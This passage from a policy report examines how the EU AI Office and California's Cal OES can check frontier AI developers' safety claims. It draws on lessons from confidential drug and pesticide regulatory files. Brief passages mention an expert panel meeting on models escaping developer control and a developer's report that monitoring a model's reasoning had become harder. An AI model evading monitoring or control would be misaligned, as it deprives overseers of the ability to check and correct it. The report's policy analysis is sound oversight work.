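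Outside researchers have no comparable right. They test models on terms the developer accepts, and a developer can refuse, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute before release. The AI Office could use its powers under Article 92 to settle questions that outside researchers can't. For example, it could run OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test on a version of Astra that refuses nothing, which would avoid any dispute over how to count refusals.

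Article 2 mainly covers examining a finished model, and its list doesn't mention training data or training run records. To check a compute figure, officials would probably have to ask for those records under Article 91. Officials also can't determine from access to a model whether a threshold is in the right place. For example, an official with Astra's weights could measure its score on the SHP2 protein test accurately and still not know whether 0.60 is a sensible limit.

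Under Article 4, the Commission can appoint independent experts to do some of this work. It can choose them through a public call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through ordinary procurement. The Commission gains some of the scientific community's skills this way, but the experts must keep what they learn confidential, so other scientists can't respond to their findings.

### Staff, pay and budget

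The AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July 2026, according to a Commission official quoted by Soares. The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team 34. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for strong enforcement, said only about 35 people worked on enforcement and wanted them to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, or roughly one company per enforcement official by Touzet's count.

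More people may be on the way. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, presented 38 additional staff as a settled expansion, but Soares reported that the posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 joined the safety and compliance teams, the total would be 110. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November open letter, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

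The number of staff is a poor measure of their skills. Most of the AI Office's safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That expertise is useful for understanding this year's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, but less useful for deciding whether one human protein is a good proxy for the design of a pathogen.

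The EU AI Office has struggled to hire. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Staff must be EU citizens, and some candidates accept other jobs during the months it takes to recruit them. At least two members of the Office had left for the British institute. Transformer also cited an estimate of €46.5 million for the Office's funding, less than half the British institute's initial £100 million.

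The Office has since filled its two most important technical vacancies. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, became head of AI safety in December 2025. The post had been empty since the Office opened in June 2024. The new lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verification, which uses mathematics to establish that a system behaves as its designers intended. He will support the testing and evaluation of models, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

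The Commission can run a frontier model without owning the expensive hardware this requires, because it can demand access to the developer's own infrastructure and specify how fast the model must respond. It would need far more computing power of its own to retrain a model away from the developer's premises, and still more to repeat a training run.

### The scientific panel

In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 experts to advise the Office for two years, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work at universities, and their fields include dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and measuring compute. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that helps to build its successors.

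Few AI companies could assemble a group as broad as the panel, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) keeps most of its 60 members from seeing confidential material. To request information from a developer, the member in charge of the task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The Office may refuse a request that it considers unnecessary, disproportionate or a security risk. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may see the developer's reply. The other members, normally 57, can offer general knowledge but can't check the reply for mistakes.

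A majority of the whole panel must support a formal warning about a model, known as a qualified alert. This protects developers from a warning based on one expert's mistake, but a member who notices a real danger must persuade 30 colleagues, most of whom may not have seen the evidence.

The panel publishes its opinions unless they would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". It can also hold hearings with outsiders and must publish the conclusions. The panel that advised the US Food and Drug Administration on sulfites also held a public meeting, and changed its recommendation afterward. If the AI panel holds hearings often, outsiders will be able to challenge its assumptions about methods, but not its reading of a particular developer's file.

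### Whether the AI Office has tested a model

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Office had conducted an evaluation under Article 92. On 24 November, Uuk reported on the open letter that urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with further steps, starting with evaluations. Three days later, the Office invited experts to a January workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes basic questions, such as what access these evaluators need and who should judge their qualifications.

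The Office may still have evaluated a model confidentially or tested models by agreement. *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model in May, while officials had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the Commission's spokesman said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began.

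The AI Office's powers were only four months old in December, and officials have to read a developer's answers before they can conclude that the answers are insufficient. The absence of a known evaluation is therefore weak evidence of incompetence, but it also means that no track record yet supports the premise that the office is competent. Drug regulators can be judged by the errors they have caught in companies' data and those they have missed. People outside the Commission can so far judge the AI Office only by its powers, its staff and the questions it has asked.

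Its question about whether new models are becoming harder to monitor was a good one, because readers of system cards could easily miss that problem among hundreds of test results.

### Cal OES

Cal OES is an emergency agency whose usual work includes wildfires and earthquakes. Technical expertise matters less there because SB 53 gives the agency so little to check. A large team of machine-learning specialists could ask better questions about a developer's incident report, but the developer wouldn't have to answer them.

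The agency also would not gain much from having its own computing power, because it has no right to obtain a model to run on it. Competence would matter more if California adopted the independent testing included in Governor Newsom's November recommendations, because the state would have to choose the testers or at least be able to recognise a bad test.

### Dependence on developers

Regulators sometimes come to serve the interests of the companies they supervise, which economists call capture. This can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on a company for information, share its view of the technology or hope to work there. All three are more likely in AI, since developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models and pay them several times what the Commission can.

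Developers also supply many of the standards. Martino Lena argues that the EU's Code of Practice sets the stages at which developers must disclose information but lets them define what is relevant. Adding experts doesn't solve this problem if they judge a model by the developer's own criteria. For example, OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but it released the model and relied mainly on its alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended. An official could confirm every measurement in that account and would still have to decide whether the release was acceptable.

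The public taxonomy that Martino Lena proposes would help officials compare such decisions if every developer had to place them on the same list. Officials could then see which companies were consistent outliers. The Office could at least see that OpenAI had set a limit, though the taxonomy would not show where the limit should be.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as a first tool of choice and reserves the Office's formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Dialogue can improve checking, because a cooperative developer will explain things that a hostile one would hide. But it also gives critics another reason to worry, because officials who rely on that cooperation have an incentive not to embarrass the company.

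The evidence from 2026 is moderately encouraging. Mätzler, who represents developers, described the preceding year of supervision as very cooperative, yet the Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily were insufficient and used its formal powers. A captured regulator would probably have accepted the documents.

### Governments' own interest in AI

A regulator that resists pressure from companies may still give in to its own government. According to the European Commission, the AI Office both enforces the rules on frontier models and promotes European AI so that society gains the economic benefits. McNeil describes the EU as a distant third behind the United States and China, and keen to catch up. An official who finds a serious problem in a model from Mistral, the leading French developer, would damage a company that the rest of the Commission wants to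 succeed.

Pressure can also come from abroad. Soares reported that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Office could therefore be too lenient towards European developers because it wants them to grow, or towards American ones because it fears tariffs. It could also be too harsh on American developers to help European ones.

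Secrecy makes these biases hard to detect. If the Office published its findings on both Mistral and OpenAI, researchers could see whether it had applied the same standard. But the panel's rules allow the EU to withhold an expert opinion to protect its own strategic interests, not just to protect a company. The conflict is sharper in the United States, where an intelligence agency decides which models fall under the government's framework.

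The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so no other regulator can compensate if it is biased.

### Knowledge held only by companies and officials

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, disagreed about SB 1047, an earlier California bill vetoed in 2024, but shared a worry about secrecy. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they pointed out that companies could build systems of world-changing capability almost entirely in secret, and that the only people who knew might be the companies' staff and perhaps a few senior officials. This objection would apply even if the regulator were competent and honest.

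They called this a power imbalance "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government". Voters can't sensibly decide how to regulate a technology if they don't know what it can do, and they may pass foolish laws or fail to act when they need to. On this view, informing the government slightly enlarges the group of insiders but leaves the public as ignorant as before.

Kokotajlo and Ball made four proposals:

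- When a developer first observes a major new capability, it should tell the public. The announcement could come through the government's AI Safety Institute without naming the developer.
- Developers should publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow.
- They should publish their reasons for believing that their models won't cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary. Scientists could comment, but no official would have to approve the document.
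- The law should protect employees who report violations or extreme risks.

These proposals leave a lot of room for confidentiality. A developer would have to disclose that a model had gained a capability but not how it was gained, so the objection gives no reason to publish architectures or data mixes. It applies most directly to information about what a model can do and how dangerous it is.

California has since adopted parts of the last two proposals in SB 53, through transparency reports and whistleblower protections. But the law keeps summaries of risk from internal use confidential, so state officials might learn of a dangerous new capability months before the public does, which is the situation Kokotajlo and Ball wanted to prevent.

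One argument for disclosing some information only to regulators is that democracies already trust officials with secrets, such as military plans, and hold them to account through elections and courts. This argument is stronger for a weakness that an enemy could exploit than for the general abilities of a product that companies sell to millions of people. It also depends on how well the checks on officials work.

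### Checks on the regulator

The EU has fairly detailed rules against conflicts of interest. Members of the scientific panel may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

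Many people with recent experience of testing frontier models gained it under contract with a developer, so a rule excluding all of them would leave a more independent but less competent group. The regulation tells the Commission to take such contracts into account but does not ban them outright. The Office is also designing a system to score the outside evaluators whom developers hire, with separate criteria for qualifications and independence, and consulted 19 organisations about it in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

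These rules cover an individual's ties to a company, but not a government's interest in the industry or the assumptions that experts share. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, for instance, sit on the panel and helped to write the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. They understand the chapter better than almost anyone, but may be less likely than a newcomer to notice what it left out.

The process for imposing and contesting fines provides a more adversarial check, because it lets people with expertise and a strong motive attack the Commission's reasoning. Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file if they promise to keep it secret, and the developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

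Developers challenge the Commission's conclusions only when it finds fault. If officials wrongly conclude that a model is safe, the developer has no reason to appeal, and scientists who might disagree have no access to the file. Judicial review is therefore much better at correcting false accusations than missed dangers. As a small exception, a business that builds on a model may comment before the Commission closes a case if the business's complaint led to it.

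Legislatures can ask what a regulator is doing. The figures on the safety unit's technical staff come from the Commission's answer to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Parliamentary questions reveal an agency's resources better than its mistakes, because a member who hasn't read a developer's file doesn't know what to ask about it.

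Employees may know exactly what regulators should ask about. The AI Office's whistleblower tool helps officials who want to find out more, but it is less helpful when officials don't want to. Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, people may go public under certain conditions if they reported a breach to an authority and got no adequate response. Few employees will want to take that risk. Employees also won't notice an error in a weapons test if they don't understand the chemistry.

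### A calculation with invented numbers

Even a competent and independent regulator will miss some flaws, and a simple calculation shows how much outsiders could add. Suppose a developer's safety claim contains a flaw. The regulator finds it with probability r, and each of n outsiders, all working independently, finds it with probability q. The flaw escapes only if everyone misses it, so the probability that at least one of them finds it is:

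1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)^n

Suppose the regulator has a 0.6 probability of finding a given flaw, and each of 20 outsiders has a probability of only 0.05. Together, the outsiders find the flaw with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 0.64, slightly better than the regulator alone. The outsiders and the regulator combined find it with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.95^20, or 0.86. If the outsiders stopped looking, the share of missed flaws would rise from 14% to 40%.

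This example treats all flaws alike, which is generous to the outsiders. Now suppose that people can see half of all flaws only from inside, with logs or weights that the developer keeps private. The outsiders never find these, but each finds any of the others with probability 0.1. An outsider still finds 5% of all flaws on average. If s is the share of flaws visible only from inside, the probability becomes:

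s × r + (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)^n]

With s at 0.5, the outsiders find 44% of all flaws. The regulator now does clearly better, finding 60%, but adding the outsiders still reduces the share of flaws missed from 40% to 22%.

Both versions assume that people's mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. Twenty outsiders who learned the same methods and read the same papers will tend to miss the same flaws. In an extreme case, they might fall into five groups of four, with everyone in a group finding exactly the same flaws, and the twenty would then find no more than five independent people would.

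| Assumption | Regulator | 20 outsiders | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each outsider finds any flaw with probability 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Half of flaws visible only from inside; 0.1 for the rest | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| As in the first row, but the outsiders work like five people | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The regulator may also share blind spots with the outsiders. If the flaws in the first row overlapped as much as possible, the combined figure would be 0.64, so the regulator would add nothing. An outsider with unusual methods is therefore worth more than another with the usual ones, and the same is true of a regulator's staff.

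Nobody knows the real values. The 0.6 is probably too high for a regulator that reads documents but never runs the model. At 0.2, the combined figures would be 0.71 in the first row and 0.55 in the second. The AI Office could estimate its own figure by planting errors in files and counting how many its staff found.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which become more common as more people look. Suppose a developer makes 100 claims, of which 10 are flawed, and each of the 20 outsiders has a 0.02 probability of wrongly objecting to any given sound claim. At least one outsider will object to about 30 of the 90 sound claims. The outsiders will also catch about 6 of the flawed claims, so only about one in six of the claims they dispute is flawed. Requiring two independent objections would reduce the number of disputed sound claims to about 5, but it would also reduce the number of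 flawed claims caught to fewer than 3.

A regulator could help sort real problems from false alarms, because it can check the logs or rerun the model. Outsiders can also test one another's objections if the evidence is public. If it isn't, a developer can dismiss a correct objection as easily as a mistaken one, and the critic can't show that the objection is correct.

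## What happened when only regulators saw drug and pesticide data

The reach premise is that a regulator's findings get to the people who rely on a company's claims, in a form that others can correct. AI regulators are too new for anyone to test this premise on them, but drug and pesticide regulators have held confidential test results for decades. Researchers have obtained some of the files and can compare what officials knew with what doctors, other agencies and the public believed.

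### Antidepressants in the journals and in the FDA's files

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. It specifies its methods in advance, reports the results they gave, and hands over raw data, which the FDA's statisticians analyse themselves. A company therefore can't measure ten outcomes and tell the FDA only about the one that turned out well, but for many years it could report only that one in a medical journal.

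Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared FDA reviews with journal articles for 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. The team got the reviews for eight of the drugs from colleagues who had obtained paper copies under the Freedom of Information Act, and the reviews for the other four from the FDA's website. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The team looked for a journal article on each trial and, if it couldn't find one, asked the manufacturer.

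| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but 48 of the 51 articles (94%) reported a positive trial. In the 11 trials that the articles recast as positive, the drug had not clearly beaten a placebo on the outcome the company chose in advance. Nine of those articles left out that result, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

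Turner and colleagues also measured how much the articles exaggerated the drugs' benefits. They compared effect sizes, where an effect size is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients' results vary). An effect size of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The average was 0.41 in the journals, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. For individual drugs, the journal figure was 11% to 69% higher.

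Errors of this size mislead researchers as well as doctors. A researcher who used the journals' figure to plan a new trial would recruit about 95 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the true effect were 0.31, that trial would have less than a 60% chance of detecting it and would need about 165 patients per group to reach 80%.

All 12 drugs still did better than placebo when the team combined their trials, so the study doesn't suggest that the FDA was wrong to approve them. FDA staff had seen the negative trials and judged each one by its original plan. Their confidential checking succeeded in establishing whether the drugs worked at all, and did so better than the open literature. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a study of 105 depression trials, concludes that nobody could have identified the recast trials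 without the FDA's reviews.

The FDA knew enough to decide whether companies could sell the drugs, but its information did not reach the doctors who had to decide which patients should take them. Those doctors relied mainly on the journals.

The 2008 study covered only the drugs' benefits, and the team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them. It also ignored pooled articles, which report several trials together. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* later found that only nine of the 74 trials were completely unpublished. But when a trial appeared only in pooled articles, readers could find the answer to its original question just 22% of the time.

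Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Journals openly reported seven of the other 15, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six had no journal article, and the company behind the remaining two combined them in a single favourable article. The published effect size was exaggerated by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs, and the exaggeration disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

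Four drugs are a small sample, but the 2022 paper concludes that new disclosure rules probably played a major role in the improvement. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish trials that companies had not registered publicly in advance. A 2007 law required public registration of many trials and created a public database of results. Lawsuits and bad publicity may also have helped. Better confidential checking can't explain the change, because the FDA had received the negative trials all along.

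### The Tamiflu trial reports

The FDA approved Tamiflu, Roche's influenza drug, in 1999. It concluded that the trials had not shown a reduction in complications such as pneumonia, and made Roche state this on the label. In 2003, a journal article combined ten of Roche's trials and concluded that Tamiflu did reduce complications and hospital admissions. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) reports that the US health department, the Australian regulator and the European Medicines Agency all made similar claims, most or all of which came from that article. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu before the 2009 influenza pandemic.

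The FDA's conclusion was on the drug's label, but few people could read the evidence behind it. The FDA criticised Roche for claiming more than the label did, but never publicly challenged the health department for doing the same. Making the FDA's conclusion public did not correct other government agencies, because they could disregard it in favour of a journal article that seemed to contain better evidence.

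Doshi and colleagues belonged to a team from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. They wanted Roche's clinical study reports, which include the plan, analysis and detailed results of each trial and can run to thousands of pages. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes an analysis in which full clinical study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items needed to judge a trial, compared with 46% for journal articles.

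Roche proposed a contract that would have required the reviewers to keep both the data and the contract itself secret, and they refused. In December 2009, Roche publicly promised to release full reports on the ten trials within days, but then sent about 3,200 pages, only part of what it had promised. Its reasons for withholding the rest changed over the next year and a half. In April 2011 it made the substitution claim about its own product, telling the reviewers, "It is the role of Global Regulatory Authorities to review detailed information".

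The regulators had not seen everything. The European Medicines Agency lacked full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. In 2011 it gave the reviewers tens of thousands of pages in response to a freedom of information request. When the reviewers published their new review in April 2014, they also released a complete set of 107 full reports, according to a timeline by the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) at Oxford.

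The team had already questioned the claim about complications in 2009. With the reports, it could see how trials had classified pneumonia, and it discovered serious adverse events in trials whose journal articles had not reported any. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, reached these conclusions about Tamiflu:

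- It relieves adults' symptoms slightly sooner. *A comparison of national seasonal influenza treatment guidelines across the Asia Pacific* gives the review's figure as 16.8 hours.
- People who take it as a precaution are less likely to develop symptoms.
- The trials can't settle whether it reduces complications, because they lacked proper definitions for diagnosing them.
- It increases the risk of nausea, vomiting, psychiatric effects and kidney problems in adults.

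Roche called the analysis flawed and published a 69-page response. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept recommending the drug, and Britain's NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, thought the review was unlikely to change its guidance. A group of influenza specialists made a more substantial objection in *The Lancet*. They argued that the trials could not show whether Tamiflu helps severely ill people, because most participants were otherwise healthy and had mild illness. The Cochrane team replied that the observational studies its critics preferred are more prone to bias than randomised trials.

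Opening the files therefore did not settle whether governments should stockpile Tamiflu, but it let Roche, doctors and health agencies dispute particular definitions and trials. Before that, they could only choose between the FDA's label and the 2003 article.

Outsiders with access to trial data helped expose a danger of the diabetes drug Avandia. Its manufacturer, GSK, agreed in a 2004 lawsuit to publish details of all its trials. Over the next three years, independent researchers combined trial results and found growing evidence that the drug harmed the heart. The FDA had warned about such risks in 2001, but Doshi and colleagues consider the public release of unpublished results critical to uncovering the evidence. The European Medicines Agency suspended the drug in 2010. In 2012, GSK pleaded guilty to withholding some safety data from the FDA, so even a regulator with strong powers had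 lacked some of the evidence.

### Pesticide studies missing from EU files

Companies that want to sell a pesticide in the EU must submit safety test results, and they pay for most of the tests themselves. In their 2022 paper *What you don't know can still hurt you*, Mie and Rudén identified a 2001 study of one form of the weedkiller glyphosate that was missing from the EU's files. They then looked for similar cases.

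Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, examined tests of whether a pesticide harms the developing brain. In these tests, laboratories give pregnant and nursing rats different doses and examine their offspring's brains and behaviour. The researchers found 35 such studies that companies had given to the US Environmental Protection Agency and for which a summary of the EU file was also accessible. Nine of the 35 (26%) were missing from the latest EU file.

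| Pesticide | How EU authorities came to know of the study | Effect on EU decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | Austria, which was assessing it for the EU, asked for it | Stricter exposure limits |
| Ethoprophos | The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) noticed that it was missing | Contributed to the end of approval |
| Pymetrozine | Germany learned of it during its assessment | Contributed to a hazard classification |
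| Fluazinam | EU assessors found it | Possible |
| Glyphosate-trimesium | Mie and Rudén told EFSA | Possible |
| Pyridaben | Mie and Rudén told EFSA | Possible |
| Fenamidone | Mie and Rudén told EFSA | Possible |
| Buprofezin | Mie and Rudén told EFSA | Unknown |
| Fenamiphos | Mie and Rudén told EFSA | None |

These findings also show that regulators did not always receive every study. EU law required companies to report all the studies they had conducted or justify leaving one out, and Mie and Rudén found no justification in any of the nine cases. The officials had no independent list of studies, so they could not tell whether a file was complete. In five of the nine cases, they learned of the missing study because two university researchers compared public documents from both sides of the Atlantic.

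Bayer, which had paid for three of the studies, denied wrongdoing. In its *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies*, it argued that it had followed the rules in force at the time and that none of the three could have changed the EU's assessment. It also said it had told EU authorities that the fenamidone study existed. Some of the gaps arose after another company took over a product, and Mie and Rudén could not determine whether the original owner had failed to pass on a study or the new owner had failed to submit it. However, European regulators told a parliamentary hearing that Bayer and Syngenta had breached their legal obligations, according to VAN's *‘Outrageous’: MEPs condemn pesticide companies for withholding toxicity data* (2023).

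Bayer's argument also depends on a company being able to judge whether a study matters. Mie and Rudén could compare a laboratory's conclusions with a regulator's in six cases. In four of them, the regulator concluded that the highest harmless dose was lower than the laboratory had said.

Regulators can also misjudge a study. An evaluation for the EPA in January 2005 found that ethoprophos changed the behaviour of young rats at every dose tested. Three months later, an EU evaluation of the same study identified no effects on behaviour, and the EU approved the pesticide in 2007. EFSA adopted the American conclusion more than a decade later, only after it had begun a new review and Mie and Rudén had drawn its attention to the EPA evaluation.

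The 26% figure applies only to one kind of test, not to pesticide studies in general. The method also can't detect a study that a company withheld from both authorities. Regulators can reduce the problem by comparing their files, without making anything public. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) already does this, according to its *Study on the transparent approval of plant protection products* (2023).

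### The move towards publication

Since these cases, regulators and lawmakers have opened much of what they once kept confidential.

| Measure | What becomes public | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency policy, in use since October 2016 | Clinical study reports, with trial plans and statistical methods | Personal data, and commercial information if the company can justify it |
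| EU Regulation 2019/1381, in force since March 2021 | Safety studies that companies submit to EFSA | Personal data, and details such as manufacturing processes if the company can justify it |
| FDA release of rejection letters, since July 2025 | The FDA's reasons for not approving a drug | Trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal data |

The European Medicines Agency publishes reports on rejected and withdrawn drugs as well as approved ones. EMA's *Clinical data publication* states that the agency considers clinical data generally not commercially confidential, although study reports may contain some information that is. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reported that the agency had turned down most of the redactions companies proposed on commercial grounds. The agency has to review each redaction, and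 for a time it suspended publication for everything except COVID-19 medicines. It resumed with new drugs that its committee assessed from September 2023. Since April 2025 the policy has also covered new uses of existing drugs, according to Halloran Consulting and Pharma IT (2025).

Regulation 2019/1381 addresses whether regulators receive studies, as well as whether the studies are published. Companies must notify EFSA of a new safety study before or when it starts, so officials can later check whether the results are missing. The duty doesn't cover studies that began before March 2021. Mie and Rudén point out that files will consist mostly of these older studies for many years, because companies rarely repeat them when they renew an approval.

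When the FDA kept its rejection letters confidential, the public had to rely on companies' accounts of them. In a 2015 study, FDA researchers compared letters with the companies' press releases about them. The companies left out 85% of the FDA's concerns about safety and effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *FDA Publishes Full Texts of Response Letters to Drug Applications*. In seven letters, the FDA reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned this, according to Pharmacy Times (2025).

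In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved. *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) noted that most of the letters were already public. The more important change came in September, when the agency released 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future ones promptly.

Companies' lawyers objected to the releases. DLA Piper (2025) warned that the FDA's letters on pending drugs could show competitors a company's strategy despite the redactions, and that prompt release would leave companies little chance to correct the FDA's mistakes. Hogan Lovells wrote in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* that it knew of no company that the FDA had asked to check the redactions. Mondaq's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* argued that the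 releases appear to break the FDA's own confidentiality rules.

These concerns are reasonable, but there appears to be no documented case of a company losing a trade secret or a market because of a published report or letter. Such a loss would be hard to trace, and the FDA has released letters on pending drugs for little more than a year. The European record is longer, so the absence of known cases there is stronger evidence against these concerns.

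Publication may also change what companies write. Citeline reported that a senior official at the drug company Janssen advised others to keep confidential commercial information out of their study reports altogether. That does no harm if the information has no bearing on safety, but if companies became vaguer about details needed to check a study, the regulator would learn less, as would everyone else.

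### How far the comparison applies to AI

Drug regulation is the best evidence for the substitution claim. The FDA received, understood and used negative trials that most readers of medical journals didn't know existed. It could also refuse to approve a drug or decide what its label had to include, which protected patients whose doctors had never heard of those trials. A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so a finding that only the Office sees may protect fewer people than one that only the FDA sees.

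The FDA also knew which trials to expect. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to register safety tests before running them. If a model is too dangerous by the developer's own standard, but each test has a 20% chance of missing this, then five independent tests have a 67% chance of producing at least one reassuring result. A regulator that receives only that result has a selective record, much like a journal article on an antidepressant. Registration would help the regulator even if the register were confidential.

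Shared standards made the drug and pesticide errors easier to find. Turner's team could compare trials because nearly all of them tested whether a drug beat a placebo, and Mie and Rudén could compare studies because laboratories followed official test guidelines. Frontier developers choose many of their own tests and thresholds. An outsider who obtained a confidential AI file might find nothing comparable, so disputes would more often be about whether the test was any good, and those disputes benefit most from a wide range of critics.

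AI models are also replaced much faster than drugs. When Turner's study appeared, the FDA had approved half of the drugs in it more than 11 years earlier, and the Cochrane team finished its review 15 years after Tamiflu's approval. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within months of GPT-5.6. If outsiders had to wait years for a model's file, most people would have stopped using the model before anyone could correct the claims about its safety. Fast replacement also weakens the case for long secrecy, because a commercial detail about a replaced model is worth less to a competitor.

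Some AI files, such as transcripts of a model answering questions about pathogens, are dangerous in a way that clinical reports aren't. The European Medicines Agency's presumption in favour of publication would therefore suit a developer's scoring rules and overall results better than those transcripts.

The most important difference in AI's favour is that outsiders can test many released models themselves. A researcher who doubts a benchmark score can often repeat the test within days, as ARC Prize did with Astra, whereas a doctor who suspected a company of hiding a failed trial could not afford to run another with hundreds of patients. The public therefore depends less on a regulator's file for information about a released model's ordinary abilities than antidepressant patients did for information about their drugs.

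Outside researchers can test a released product, but not a model that a developer uses only internally. If the developer left a bad result out of its confidential risk summary for Cal OES, researchers would also have no file from a second regulator, like the one Mie and Rudén had, to compare the summary with.

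## Access for auditors and approved researchers

A developer or a government can let selected outsiders examine confidential material without publishing it. These outsiders could test a model that a company uses only internally, or compare a confidential risk summary with the evidence behind it. How much this helps depends on who chooses the outsiders, what they may publish and who can stop them.

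| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsiders | What they may publish | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers approved under the EU's Digital Services Act | A national authority | Their results, which they must make public | The authority; the company can only object |
| Private auditors, as proposed in 2026 | Usually the company | A summary or redacted report | The company, by not hiring them |
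| Evaluators working inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Their conclusions, after redactions | Anthropic, by ending their access |
| Outside lawyers and experts in EU proceedings | The accused developer | Nothing from the file | The European Commission, which sets the terms |

### Approved researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, lets outside scientists study a company's confidential data. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It shows how a right to read an AI developer's technical file could work, but researchers can't use it for that purpose because it doesn't cover general-purpose models as such, and the AI Act has no equivalent.

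The Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority in the country where the platform is based, decides on each application. The project must study systemic risks in the EU or the measures that platforms take against them. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also show that they need the data and can keep it secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

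If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to provide the data, and the coordinator decides whether to accept the changes.

The detailed rules for confidential data took effect only on 29 October 2025. Enforcement began with an easier part of Article 40, which lets researchers study data that platforms already make public. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. Companies that obstruct access to public data will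 probably also dispute requests for confidential data, so a similar law for AI would need a regulator willing to overrule them.

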